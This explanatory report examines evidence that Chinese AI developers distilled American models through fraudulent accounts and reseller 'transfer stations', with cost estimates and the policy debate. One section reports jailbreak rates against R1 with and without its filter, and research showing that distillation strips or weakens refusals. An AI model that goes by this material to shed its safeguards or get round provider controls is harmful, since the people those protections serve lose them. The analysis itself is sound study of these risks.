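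A small student can do worse with a better teacher, an effect researchers call the *capacity gap*. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models of up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long reasoning traces and often learn more from short, simple ones. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reproduced the capacity gap in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a large controlled study at Apple with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. As the teacher improved, it became harder for the student to imitate, and eventually the student's performance fell.

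A company whose base model has hundreds of billions of parameters should have less trouble with the capacity gap, though these experiments don't reach that scale. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes that earlier work had not examined how much the gap matters under realistic conditions.

Busbridge and colleagues also studied when distillation is a better use of compute than ordinary training. They tested the original form of distillation, with full access to the teacher's probabilities. When the teacher already existed and the budget was modest, distillation produced a better student, but ordinary training always caught up given enough data or compute. If a developer also has to train the teacher and wants only one student, training the student directly is better. Distillation therefore saves money mainly when someone has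 already paid for the teacher, as is the case for a company copying a rival's model.

**Which tasks the distiller samples.** A skill that doesn't appear in the collected text mostly doesn't transfer, as the Natural Questions results showed. Copying one skill therefore takes far fewer queries than copying all of them. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) accordingly treats the main threat as a distiller that concentrates its queries on one valuable skill, such as coding or math.

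Developers of closed models now often hide the full reasoning trace or show only a summary. This removes some of the best training material, but not all of it. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter student on reasoning text from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The student scored 52% to 55% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 3.4% when trained on only questions and final answers. The 3.4% score is partly due to the student having learned to answer without working through the problem, so it probably understates how much useful information the answers contain. Summaries transferred less ability than full traces, but still a useful amount.

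### Can a student surpass its teacher?

A student model can outperform its teacher on narrow skills, usually when its training includes more than imitating the teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% on six tasks, including several math contests, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.8%. With plain on-policy distillation, the same student averaged about 65.7%.

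*Dr. OPD* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A 1.7-billion-parameter student beat its 4-billion-parameter teacher at math when the method used the correctness of the student's own answers to decide which of the teacher's signals to follow more closely. When the student only imitated the teacher, it remained well behind. The largest size gap was in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), where a 0.6-billion-parameter student beat an 8-billion-parameter teacher, but only on one type of logic puzzle.

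These teachers were small open-weight models whose probabilities the researchers could read, and most of the tasks had answers that a program can check. The results don't show that a student could overtake a frontier model in general by training on its text, but they do suggest that a developer that is behind could distill to get close to the teacher on a skill, then use RL to improve further. From then on, the developer's own compute and problem sets matter more than further copying.

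*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used 24 teacher models to help train a 1.7-billion-parameter student from scratch. The strongest teachers didn't always give the best results. Even teachers that were smaller than the student, or trained on less text, could improve it if the researchers balanced the teacher's signal against ordinary training.

### Do refusals and other safeguards carry over?

Some safeguards sit outside the model, so distillation can't transfer them. DeepSeek, for example, runs a separate filter around R1. When DeepSeek tested R1 with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safeguards, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. Someone who downloads R1 or distills it doesn't get the filter.

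Refusals are different because they are text, so a student can learn to refuse if the teacher's refusals are in the training data. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models produced less toxic text when trained on more ChatGPT conversations, because those conversations included refusals. But a distiller who wants coding ability will ask coding questions, and has little reason to collect refusals or keep any that come back.

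Distillation can also weaken the student's existing safeguards. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that distilling R1's reasoning into another model reduced that model's safety in every test, and recommends new safety training afterwards. Fine-tuning of any kind can have this effect, but distillation did more harm in one comparison. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) trained small models from four families on the same prompts, with either a teacher's answers or human-written ones. Both versions began answering stereotype-inviting questions that the original models had refused, and the distilled version did so more often.

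The safety behavior that survives distillation may be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied a Llama model distilled from R1 and found that whether it refused depended on the opening sentence of its reasoning. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually over the whole trace. The distilled model may have copied the appearance of deliberation without all of its function. But whether a model was distilled doesn't determine how safe it is. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found both robust and vulnerable models among the distilled and RL-trained models it tested, and *aiXamine* (2026) found very different safety profiles in models distilled by different methods from the same base.

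Developers can deliberately transfer safeguards, but doing so can weaken the student's reasoning. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, and produced students that learned its safety behavior without the excessive refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), however, students trained on a teacher's refusals became easier to jailbreak. Removing borderline refusals from the data largely fixed that, but the students still lost some of their ability to reason. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), reasoning also got worse in every pairing where a model learned safety from a different model family, though one distilled R1 model gained 25.3% in safety. These losses give a developer racing to catch up a reason to copy a teacher's skills without its refusals.

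## What is the evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models?

American companies have good evidence that people working for several Chinese developers sent millions of requests to closed models, in breach of the owners' terms of use. The developers probably trained on many of the answers. However, no accuser has publicly shown that particular answers were used to train a finished Chinese model. Some of the US government's more specific claims are also unproven or contain errors.

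### What the American companies disclosed

OpenAI was the first to complain. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House select committee on China. The News quoted OpenAI as saying in the memo that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions through third-party services that hid the source of requests. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. FDD's summary of the memo doesn't include a count of requests.

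Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. According to The Standard, it told them that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

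| Developer | Claude exchanges | Main targets | Anthropic's link to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agents, software engineering, long tasks | operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, use of software tools | request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fit MiniMax's public product plans |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
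| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions | request metadata that led to specific researchers |

Request metadata is the technical information that comes with each request, apart from its text. Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies told it they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

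The four counts add up to about 45.4 million exchanges. SCSP gives a total of 44.8 million, apparently because it added the Alibaba figure to Anthropic's rounded figure of 16 million. Alibaba accounts for almost two-thirds of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the four, accounts for about 0.3%.

Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges average 640,000 a day, but only about 26 a day per account. An account with that volume looks like a busy customer's. Anthropic says distillers can be recognized by the pattern across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

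Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Google's security researchers also documented a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract reasoning traces, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from CNAS, another Washington think tank. CNAS notes that Google didn't explicitly identify who was responsible. Yusuf Mahmood, who works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, nevertheless told the House committee in April that Google was among the companies that had accused Chinese developers.

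### What the US government added

On 23 April 2026, the White House said in a memo that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3, using an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and two other senior officials made similar claims, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

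The advisory of 8 September is the most detailed official account. In it, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six developers of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, and list many of the American models involved.

| Developer | Dates in the advisory | Main American models | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | training R1 and V3 |
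| Moonshot | since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 and others | training Kimi K2 (GPT-4o) and K3 (Fable 5) |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Qwen's coding, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | improving M2's reasoning and coding |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 series | improving Step 4's coding and agent skills |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | model development |

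The agencies don't give a count for each company or publish the underlying evidence. But they seem to know things that an American developer could hardly learn from its own logs, such as how the Chinese companies tested whether the answers they received had been tampered with. The agencies may therefore have their own intelligence, though outsiders can't tell how much of the advisory comes from it and how much repeats what American companies told them.

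### How did the requests get through?

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but Chinese developers can reach it through resellers, which Chinese users call "transfer stations". A reseller controls many accounts, passes its customers' requests to the American model and sends back the replies, so the American company sees the reseller's accounts rather than the customers. If the company closes one account, the reseller opens another. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

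This trade means the counts could be too high or too low. Resellers mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so some exchanges that Anthropic attributed to a developer may belong to somebody else. SCSP cautions that using a transfer station isn't proof of distillation. Anthropic's figures could also miss distillation through cloud services. CNAS explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' text with model developers.

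### What would 28.8 million exchanges cost?

If Claude wrote 2,000 tokens in each of Alibaba's exchanges, it wrote 57.6 billion tokens in total. These would cost $1.44 million at the launch price of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was $25 per million output tokens. At the $30 per million that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5, according to *Weekly AI Roundup* (2026), they would cost $1.73 million.

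The number of tokens is much less certain than the price. CNAS reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long, they contained 270 to 720 billion tokens and cost $6.8 million to $18 million at $25 per million tokens. This cost estimate is too high if some of the tokens Lambert counted were input tokens, which are cheaper.

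Input can still be a large part of the bill for AI agents, because an agent rereads its instructions and files at every step. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach logged 115 requests that averaged about 119,000 input tokens and only 700 output tokens. Almost 95% of the input was repeated text, which developers charge less to process. At Opus 4.5's launch prices, with repeated input at a tenth of the usual $5 per million tokens, each request would cost about 10 cents, and 28.8 million requests would cost about $3 million.

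These estimates all use list prices. Alibaba may have paid less, since the agencies say that Chinese developers saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams. Even $18 million is much less than the cost of a frontier training run, which CNAS puts at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But buying that data might have cost very little. DeepSeek's 150,000 known Claude exchanges would cost $7,500 at 2,000 output tokens each, and under $100,000 at the top of Lambert's range. A better objection is that the figure covers only V3's final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek states in its technical report. It also leaves out what American companies spent building any teacher models.

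### How have the companies and Beijing replied?

None of the six companies named in the advisory answered questions about it, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter, and DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo.

DeepSeek had given a fuller answer in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that it had trained R1's base model on web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI models, and that the base model might have learned from them indirectly.

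The Chinese government has rejected the accusations every time. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the claims about Moonshot lacked "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry responded to the September advisory within a day, calling distillation a normal and neutral technique and threatening countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

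The ministry also accuses the United States of a double standard, because American companies have distilled Chinese models. Many of those models are open-weight, and their developers generally allow others to build on them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid rivals from training on their outputs. The comparison shows that distillation is common, but it doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

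### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used Claude on a large scale against Anthropic's terms | Well supported |
| Alibaba did so too | Plausible |
| The published counts are roughly right | Plausible |
| The four developers trained models on the answers | Plausible |
| StepFun and Z.AI distilled American models | Plausible |
| Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 | Unproven |
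| DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train V3 | Unproven (impossible for R1) |
| Distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development | Unproven |
| The Chinese government knew | Unproven |

The evidence of access is strongest for the three developers in Anthropic's February disclosure. Anthropic matched several kinds of data and traced some accounts to individuals, and OpenAI separately described similar behavior by DeepSeek employees. Anthropic's claim about Alibaba may well be just as sound, but the company has explained it less fully in public. For StepFun and Z.AI, the main evidence is the assertion of the three US agencies.

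No outsider has checked the counts. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin (2026) that American companies have lobbied rather than sued, partly because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. As a result, no court has examined the logs.

Anthropic also had reasons to make the problem look serious. In its June letter, it asked Congress for tighter limits on China's access to computing power and for antitrust rules that would let American developers share information about distillers, according to RANE (2026). But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it awkward to announce that a rival had copied millions of answers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well any frontier developer could defend its lead against China.

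#### Did the answers go into training?

Account traffic shows that someone used a model, but not what they did with the answers. A developer's engineers might use Claude to write ordinary software, or test it against their own model. The US agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for internal software development, so some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may not have been for distillation.

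Other requests are harder to explain that way. DeepSeek's accounts gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write reasoning that might have led to them, which produces the kind of text developers use to train reasoning models. They also had Claude grade answers against criteria, as a developer would during reinforcement learning. An engineer who wanted help with a program would have little reason to make either request thousands of times.

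CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to run these campaigns if the campaigns didn't help them. It adds that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice was widespread. But ByteDance isn't one of the six accused companies, and a remark about the industry is weak evidence against any particular developer.

The volume was large enough to be useful. CNAS exaggerates, however, in saying that the tokens extracted by the three developers, even divided among them, exceed the data used to fine-tune R1 "by orders of magnitude". An equal three-way split of Lambert's estimate would give each developer 50 to 133 billion tokens, or roughly 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates for R1. The split wasn't equal, though, and DeepSeek's share would be only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens. Even a small set of examples can matter,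 as Muennighoff and colleagues showed when they improved a model with just 1,000 reasoning traces.

#### Do the Chinese models show signs of copying?

Some models give the wrong name when users ask who they are, but this is weak evidence of distillation. A model could call itself Claude because it was trained on Claude's replies to a developer's prompts, or because its training data included public web pages with conversations with Claude. In December 2023, users found that an American model, Google's Gemini Pro, also sometimes gave the wrong name, calling itself Baidu's chatbot when they asked in Chinese.

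Writing style is another possible clue. In March 2025, Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that its classifiers attributed 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI's models. Yet the same classifiers found almost no match for Microsoft's phi-4, even though Microsoft says it trained phi-4 largely on synthetic data and names GPT-4 as its teacher. If the test can miss a model with a known OpenAI teacher, its result for R1 is hard to interpret. FDD reports that some developers also claimed the mid-2025 version of R1 had copied Google's Gemini. A similar style can come from direct distillation, AI-written web pages or similar training data.

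A conclusive experiment would train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. CNAS points out that only the Chinese developers have what this experiment requires.

#### Did Moonshot use Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3?

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation on X. He wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). China's Commerce Ministry also cited the short interval.

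The interval between Fable 5 becoming available and K3's release was longer than Xian suggested. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported that the US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June. Some people therefore had access by then, almost five weeks before K3's release. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had imposed temporary export controls on the model after Amazon researchers got around its safeguards. Those controls would have made it harder for Moonshot to collect the model's answers for part of that time.

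Even 15 days might be enough to fine-tune an existing model on new answers, though not to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. Xian's argument therefore rules out Fable as the source of most of K3's abilities, but not the possibility that K3 was fine-tuned on Fable's answers late in its development.

Moonshot could have used Fable, but nobody has shown publicly that it did. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence for his claim that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. The advisory repeats the claim without publishing any evidence. Anthropic's count of 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges dates from February, before Fable 5 existed, so it isn't evidence that Moonshot used that model.

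#### Do the advisory's dates add up?

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and last updated it in May, so neither American model could have contributed to any version of R1 unless DeepSeek had access before its release.

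"V3" could refer to a later version. DeepSeek kept the name through V3.2, whose final version came out in December 2025, and replaced it with V4 in April 2026, as Agent Phenomenology also indicates. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were available in time for V3.2. But the agencies say the distillation took place by mid-2025, which contradicts this reading, so either the dates or the list of models must be wrong.

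The list for Moonshot mistakenly includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, which is open-weight, so using it isn't unauthorized distillation. These mistakes don't clear DeepSeek or Moonshot, but they are a reason to be cautious about other details in the advisory that nobody outside the government can check.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development. A company can run a large campaign and still get most of its progress from its own research, so the inference needs separate evidence about what the copied answers contributed. The agencies offer no public evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. The Next Web observed that they also do not say Beijing ordered the campaigns.

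## How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Distillation probably explains some of China's progress, but not most of it. It seems to have saved Chinese developers a few months on particular skills, while their own training methods, their chips and published research account for much of the rest. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, and the American crackdown, which might help show this, is too recent to judge.

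### A few months on some skills, or on everything?

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They write that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper but don't say by how much. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation, Seth reported. If he is right, distillation has halved China's lag. But he was speaking at a conference, not publishing a calculation, and his company wanted tighter export controls.

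Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, is a prominent skeptic of distillation's importance. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he agreed that Anthropic had reason to be concerned but didn't consider distillation crucial to Chinese developers' abilities. After Kimi K3 came out, he estimated in a podcast that copying might gain a developer a few months in a specific field (*Open models recap*).

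Both men think distillation saves months, but they disagree about whether it does so for a few skills or for the whole model. The answer depends on how developers use the copied text.

### Where copied answers enter training

A developer first trains a base model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tunes it on worked examples, and finally has it practice on problems through reinforcement learning (RL). Copied reasoning traces are most useful as worked examples. They get the model started in a field where it would otherwise fail nearly every problem.

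Lambert argues that much work remains after that. Most of the compute in RL goes into generating the student's own attempts, which another company's model can't supply. As developers spend more on RL, the copied examples account for less of the final result.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a model builder at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the copied examples aren't necessary. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries, its developer can generate a hundred attempts, keep the correct one and train on it. This takes more compute than copying. DeepSeek's experiment in training R1's base model with reinforcement learning alone supports the argument, although that base model had already been trained on web pages containing answers by OpenAI models.

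Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks RL has made distillation more valuable. He argues in the newsletter's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that Chinese developers can use American models as teachers during RL instead of building all their practice tasks and grading systems from scratch. Lambert replied that a large RL run involves tens of millions of attempts, so having Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 grade them would be slow and extremely expensive.

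The expense may be less of an obstacle than Lambert suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If it read 50,000 tokens per attempt and wrote a 1,000-token verdict, each grading would cost 28 cents, and 20 to 40 million gradings would cost $5.6 million to $11.2 million. A company training a frontier model could afford that. Getting so many requests through would be harder, because a single run would need roughly as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's entire campaign. Lambert also doubts that a frontier model would grade better than a smaller model built for the job. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, but its known traffic was far too small for a large RL run.

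Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates how much compute distillation saves. Many Chinese developers have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI estimated that without distillation, the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would have needed several times as much base-model training to score as well on graduate science questions, and a far larger multiple to score as well on math.

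Savings across a broad range of skills are probably smaller. Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a developer's compute go several times further, which narrows a tenfold compute disadvantage but doesn't close it.

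### What else could explain the progress?

SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", because benchmark scores can't distinguish Chinese engineering from copying. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists distillation as one of several American contributions to China's progress, along with smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers, and help from American models in everyday work. A Chinese engineer who uses Claude to fix training software, for example, benefits from it without distilling it.

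Some Chinese engineering clearly didn't come from distillation. When a model reads a long document, it stores intermediate results for every token in a memory cache. According to insufferable.dev's *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), an anonymous blog post, DeepSeek's first model needed 389 gigabytes of cache per million tokens, while V4.1-Flash needs 890 megabytes, about 437 times less. DeepSeek couldn't have learned to shrink the cache from Claude's answers, which don't show how Claude manages its memory. A smaller cache lets a developer generate more practice attempts on the same chips, though it doesn't make a model smarter by itself. Fedasiuk also credits Chinese developers with R1's changes to RL and with Moonshot's "agent swarms", in which many AI agents work on a task together.

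Talent is harder to assess. Lambert and Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, visited Chinese developers in April. Brand described teams of 200 to 300 people, mostly in their mid-20s, who concentrated on making one model good. Epoch AI thinks the leading American companies probably have the best researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, but lower pay helps a Chinese company's budget go further.

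Following also costs less than leading, even without distillation. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it helped to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. The leader pays for failed experiments and shows other developers what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

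Domestic data seems to explain little. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the investor Kevin Xu reports that China has no equivalent of the American companies that pay experts to write and grade training examples. One Chinese team told him it had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor. Xu therefore sees distillation as a substitute for missing data, and expects that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback while a Chinese data industry grew. He expects big technology companies to need distillation less because they have data from their other businesses. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, the largest of the four, is evidence against this.

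Access to chips is a stronger candidate than distillation for explaining China's progress. Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese developers' access to smuggled and offshore chips grew substantially in the six to nine months before July 2026. Brand adds that these companies have fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their computing power for training.

### Does more copying go with better models?

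The companies known to have copied most don't have the best models, which is evidence against distillation being the main cause of China's progress. DeepSeek had about 1% as many known Claude exchanges as MiniMax, yet its models have repeatedly led the Chinese field since 2025 and MiniMax's never have. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, uses DeepSeek's low count to question how much distillation contributes. But the comparison covers only the Claude traffic that Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may have copied more from other American models.

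American developers of open models can legally download strong Chinese models and distill them, with full access to the probabilities that closed models hide. If distilling a strong model were enough, they should have caught up by now. But in July, Lambert and Brand ranked no American company among the top five open-model developers. Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Chinese models to get its own RL started, and its Inkling model scored respectably but below the frontier. Distillation alone therefore isn't enough to catch up, though it may still be necessary.

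Even choosing the right teacher model is difficult. Lambert says a leading open collection of reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and researchers who tried stronger teachers have struggled to produce a better one. He isn't sure that fine-tuning his own Olmo model on Claude's reasoning traces would make it smarter.

### Does progress slow when access is cut?

Chhabra says that by July, Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that it said were helping distillers. If distillation matters as much as he thinks, Chinese models should fall further behind once their developers have used up the data they already collected.

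Chinese models do appear to be further behind. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), points out that Artificial Analysis no longer ranks any Chinese model in its top ten. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks 12th. But Artificial Analysis changed its index in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more private test questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the old version.

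Other causes could have widened the gap. 祁 suggests that American companies are using their own AI models to speed up their research. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months, citing both export controls and the distillation crackdown. The gap also grew during 2025, while DeepSeek and Moonshot were distilling American models, according to the agencies. A better test would track Chinese models' scores on the same private questions for at least six months after the crackdown.

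### Are Chinese models closest on the skills they copied?

The distillers mostly asked Claude about coding and agent tasks, where Chinese models do well. Kimi K3 came first on one of Artificial Analysis's agent tests. Brand found it about as good as GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for his programming, although it missed unusual cases that OpenAI's models caught. But Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that American models are far ahead on CritPt, a physics benchmark.

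Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would RL. A program can check whether code runs or an agent has completed a task, so developers can train these skills cheaply without a teacher model. They also have a reason to, because customers pay for these skills. Legal and creative writing would be a better test, because automatic checks are much less useful there. The agencies list both among the skills DeepSeek copied. If DeepSeek's models were unusually close to American ones in these skills, copying would be a more likely explanation.

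### How quickly do Chinese models catch up?

A lab can distill a model only after it is released, but it can then collect the model's answers and fine-tune on them within weeks. Labs that rely heavily on distillation should therefore catch up quickly whenever a strong model is released.

The timing of releases gives mixed evidence on how much distillation explains. DeepSeek released R1 only a month after the full version of o1, even though OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of getting around that protection. GPT-4, however, was on sale for 14 months before a Chinese model surpassed it. Kimi K3 arrived more than four months after the American model it roughly matched, which left time for both distillation and original work. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for distillation from it to have affected K3.

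### Do Chinese models lead anywhere?

K3's first place on an agent test and DeepSeek's small memory cache are evidence of original work, because a model that only imitated its teachers would rarely beat all of them. They don't rule out distillation, since a student can overtake its teacher on a narrow skill if it also goes through reinforcement learning. American companies have seen this with their own models. Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of that lead to good distillation from Opus.

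Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, study how much distillation contributes to China's AI progress. Even a rough test on an open Chinese base model would give policymakers a better estimate than one from a conference remark, though it couldn't reproduce Moonshot's or DeepSeek's private methods.

### What does copying do to the leader?

Copying can bring a follower close to the leader, but the follower still needs its own advances to take the lead overall. If Chinese progress depends mostly on distilling American models, a slowdown by American developers would slow China too, but if it is mostly homegrown, Chinese developers would keep going and could pass the Americans. Tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the source of China's progress matters more than its current lag for deciding whether the United States can slow down without being overtaken.

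Blocking distillation could also backfire. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert relays Xu's suggestion that developers who rely on distillation may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. On this view, a crackdown would help the United States in the short term but strengthen China's industry later. The argument is speculative, and it assumes that Chinese developers aren't already learning those techniques, although their work on RL suggests they are.

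Distillation also makes frontier research less profitable. Just Security explains that American developers spend billions on training and try to earn the money back through subscriptions and paid access. A rival that trains on their models' answers saves money on data and can charge less. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) uses a simplified economic model of this competition and finds that users can benefit from better AI models on the market. But a leading developer that expects to earn less from its next model has less reason to fund it.

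Thompson thinks the threat to profits is exaggerated, because even a free model costs money to run. Suppose three suppliers can provide the same AI service for $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If customers need all three, the price settles around $20, and the cheapest supplier earns $10 a unit while the most expensive earns nothing. Thompson expects Anthropic and OpenAI to be among the cheapest, since they spend months making each level of capability cheaper to provide before rivals reach it. K3's output tokens cost $15 per million, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the two models' answers cost the same if K3 needs twice as many tokens for each question.

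#### Should the leaders withhold their best models?

A company can protect a model from distillation by keeping it for internal use or selling it only to selected customers. Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and Brand expects the most advanced models to become less accessible. Developers could also offer a model only inside their own products and not let outside software send it requests directly. Lambert doubts that any leading company will risk giving up the business of selling direct access soon.

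Withholding a new model is expensive because customers can switch to a competitor. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models two developers that decide each month whether to release a new version or let the old one age. It estimates that each release costs at most a few percent of the leading developers' combined annual revenue, and possibly well under 1%. In its data, Anthropic produced eight of 30 frontier releases, and its median release came one week after a rival's. A company that held back its best model for six months to hinder Chinese distillers would probably lose customers to other American companies first.

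It would also lose the usage data that helps improve the next model, and some of its influence over how people use AI. Thompson points to cybersecurity, where American restrictions have already pushed some defenders toward Chinese models. Withholding makes more sense for a dangerous capability than for ordinary office work, where the lost sales are large and an adversary gains less from copying.

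#### Open weights spread what was copied

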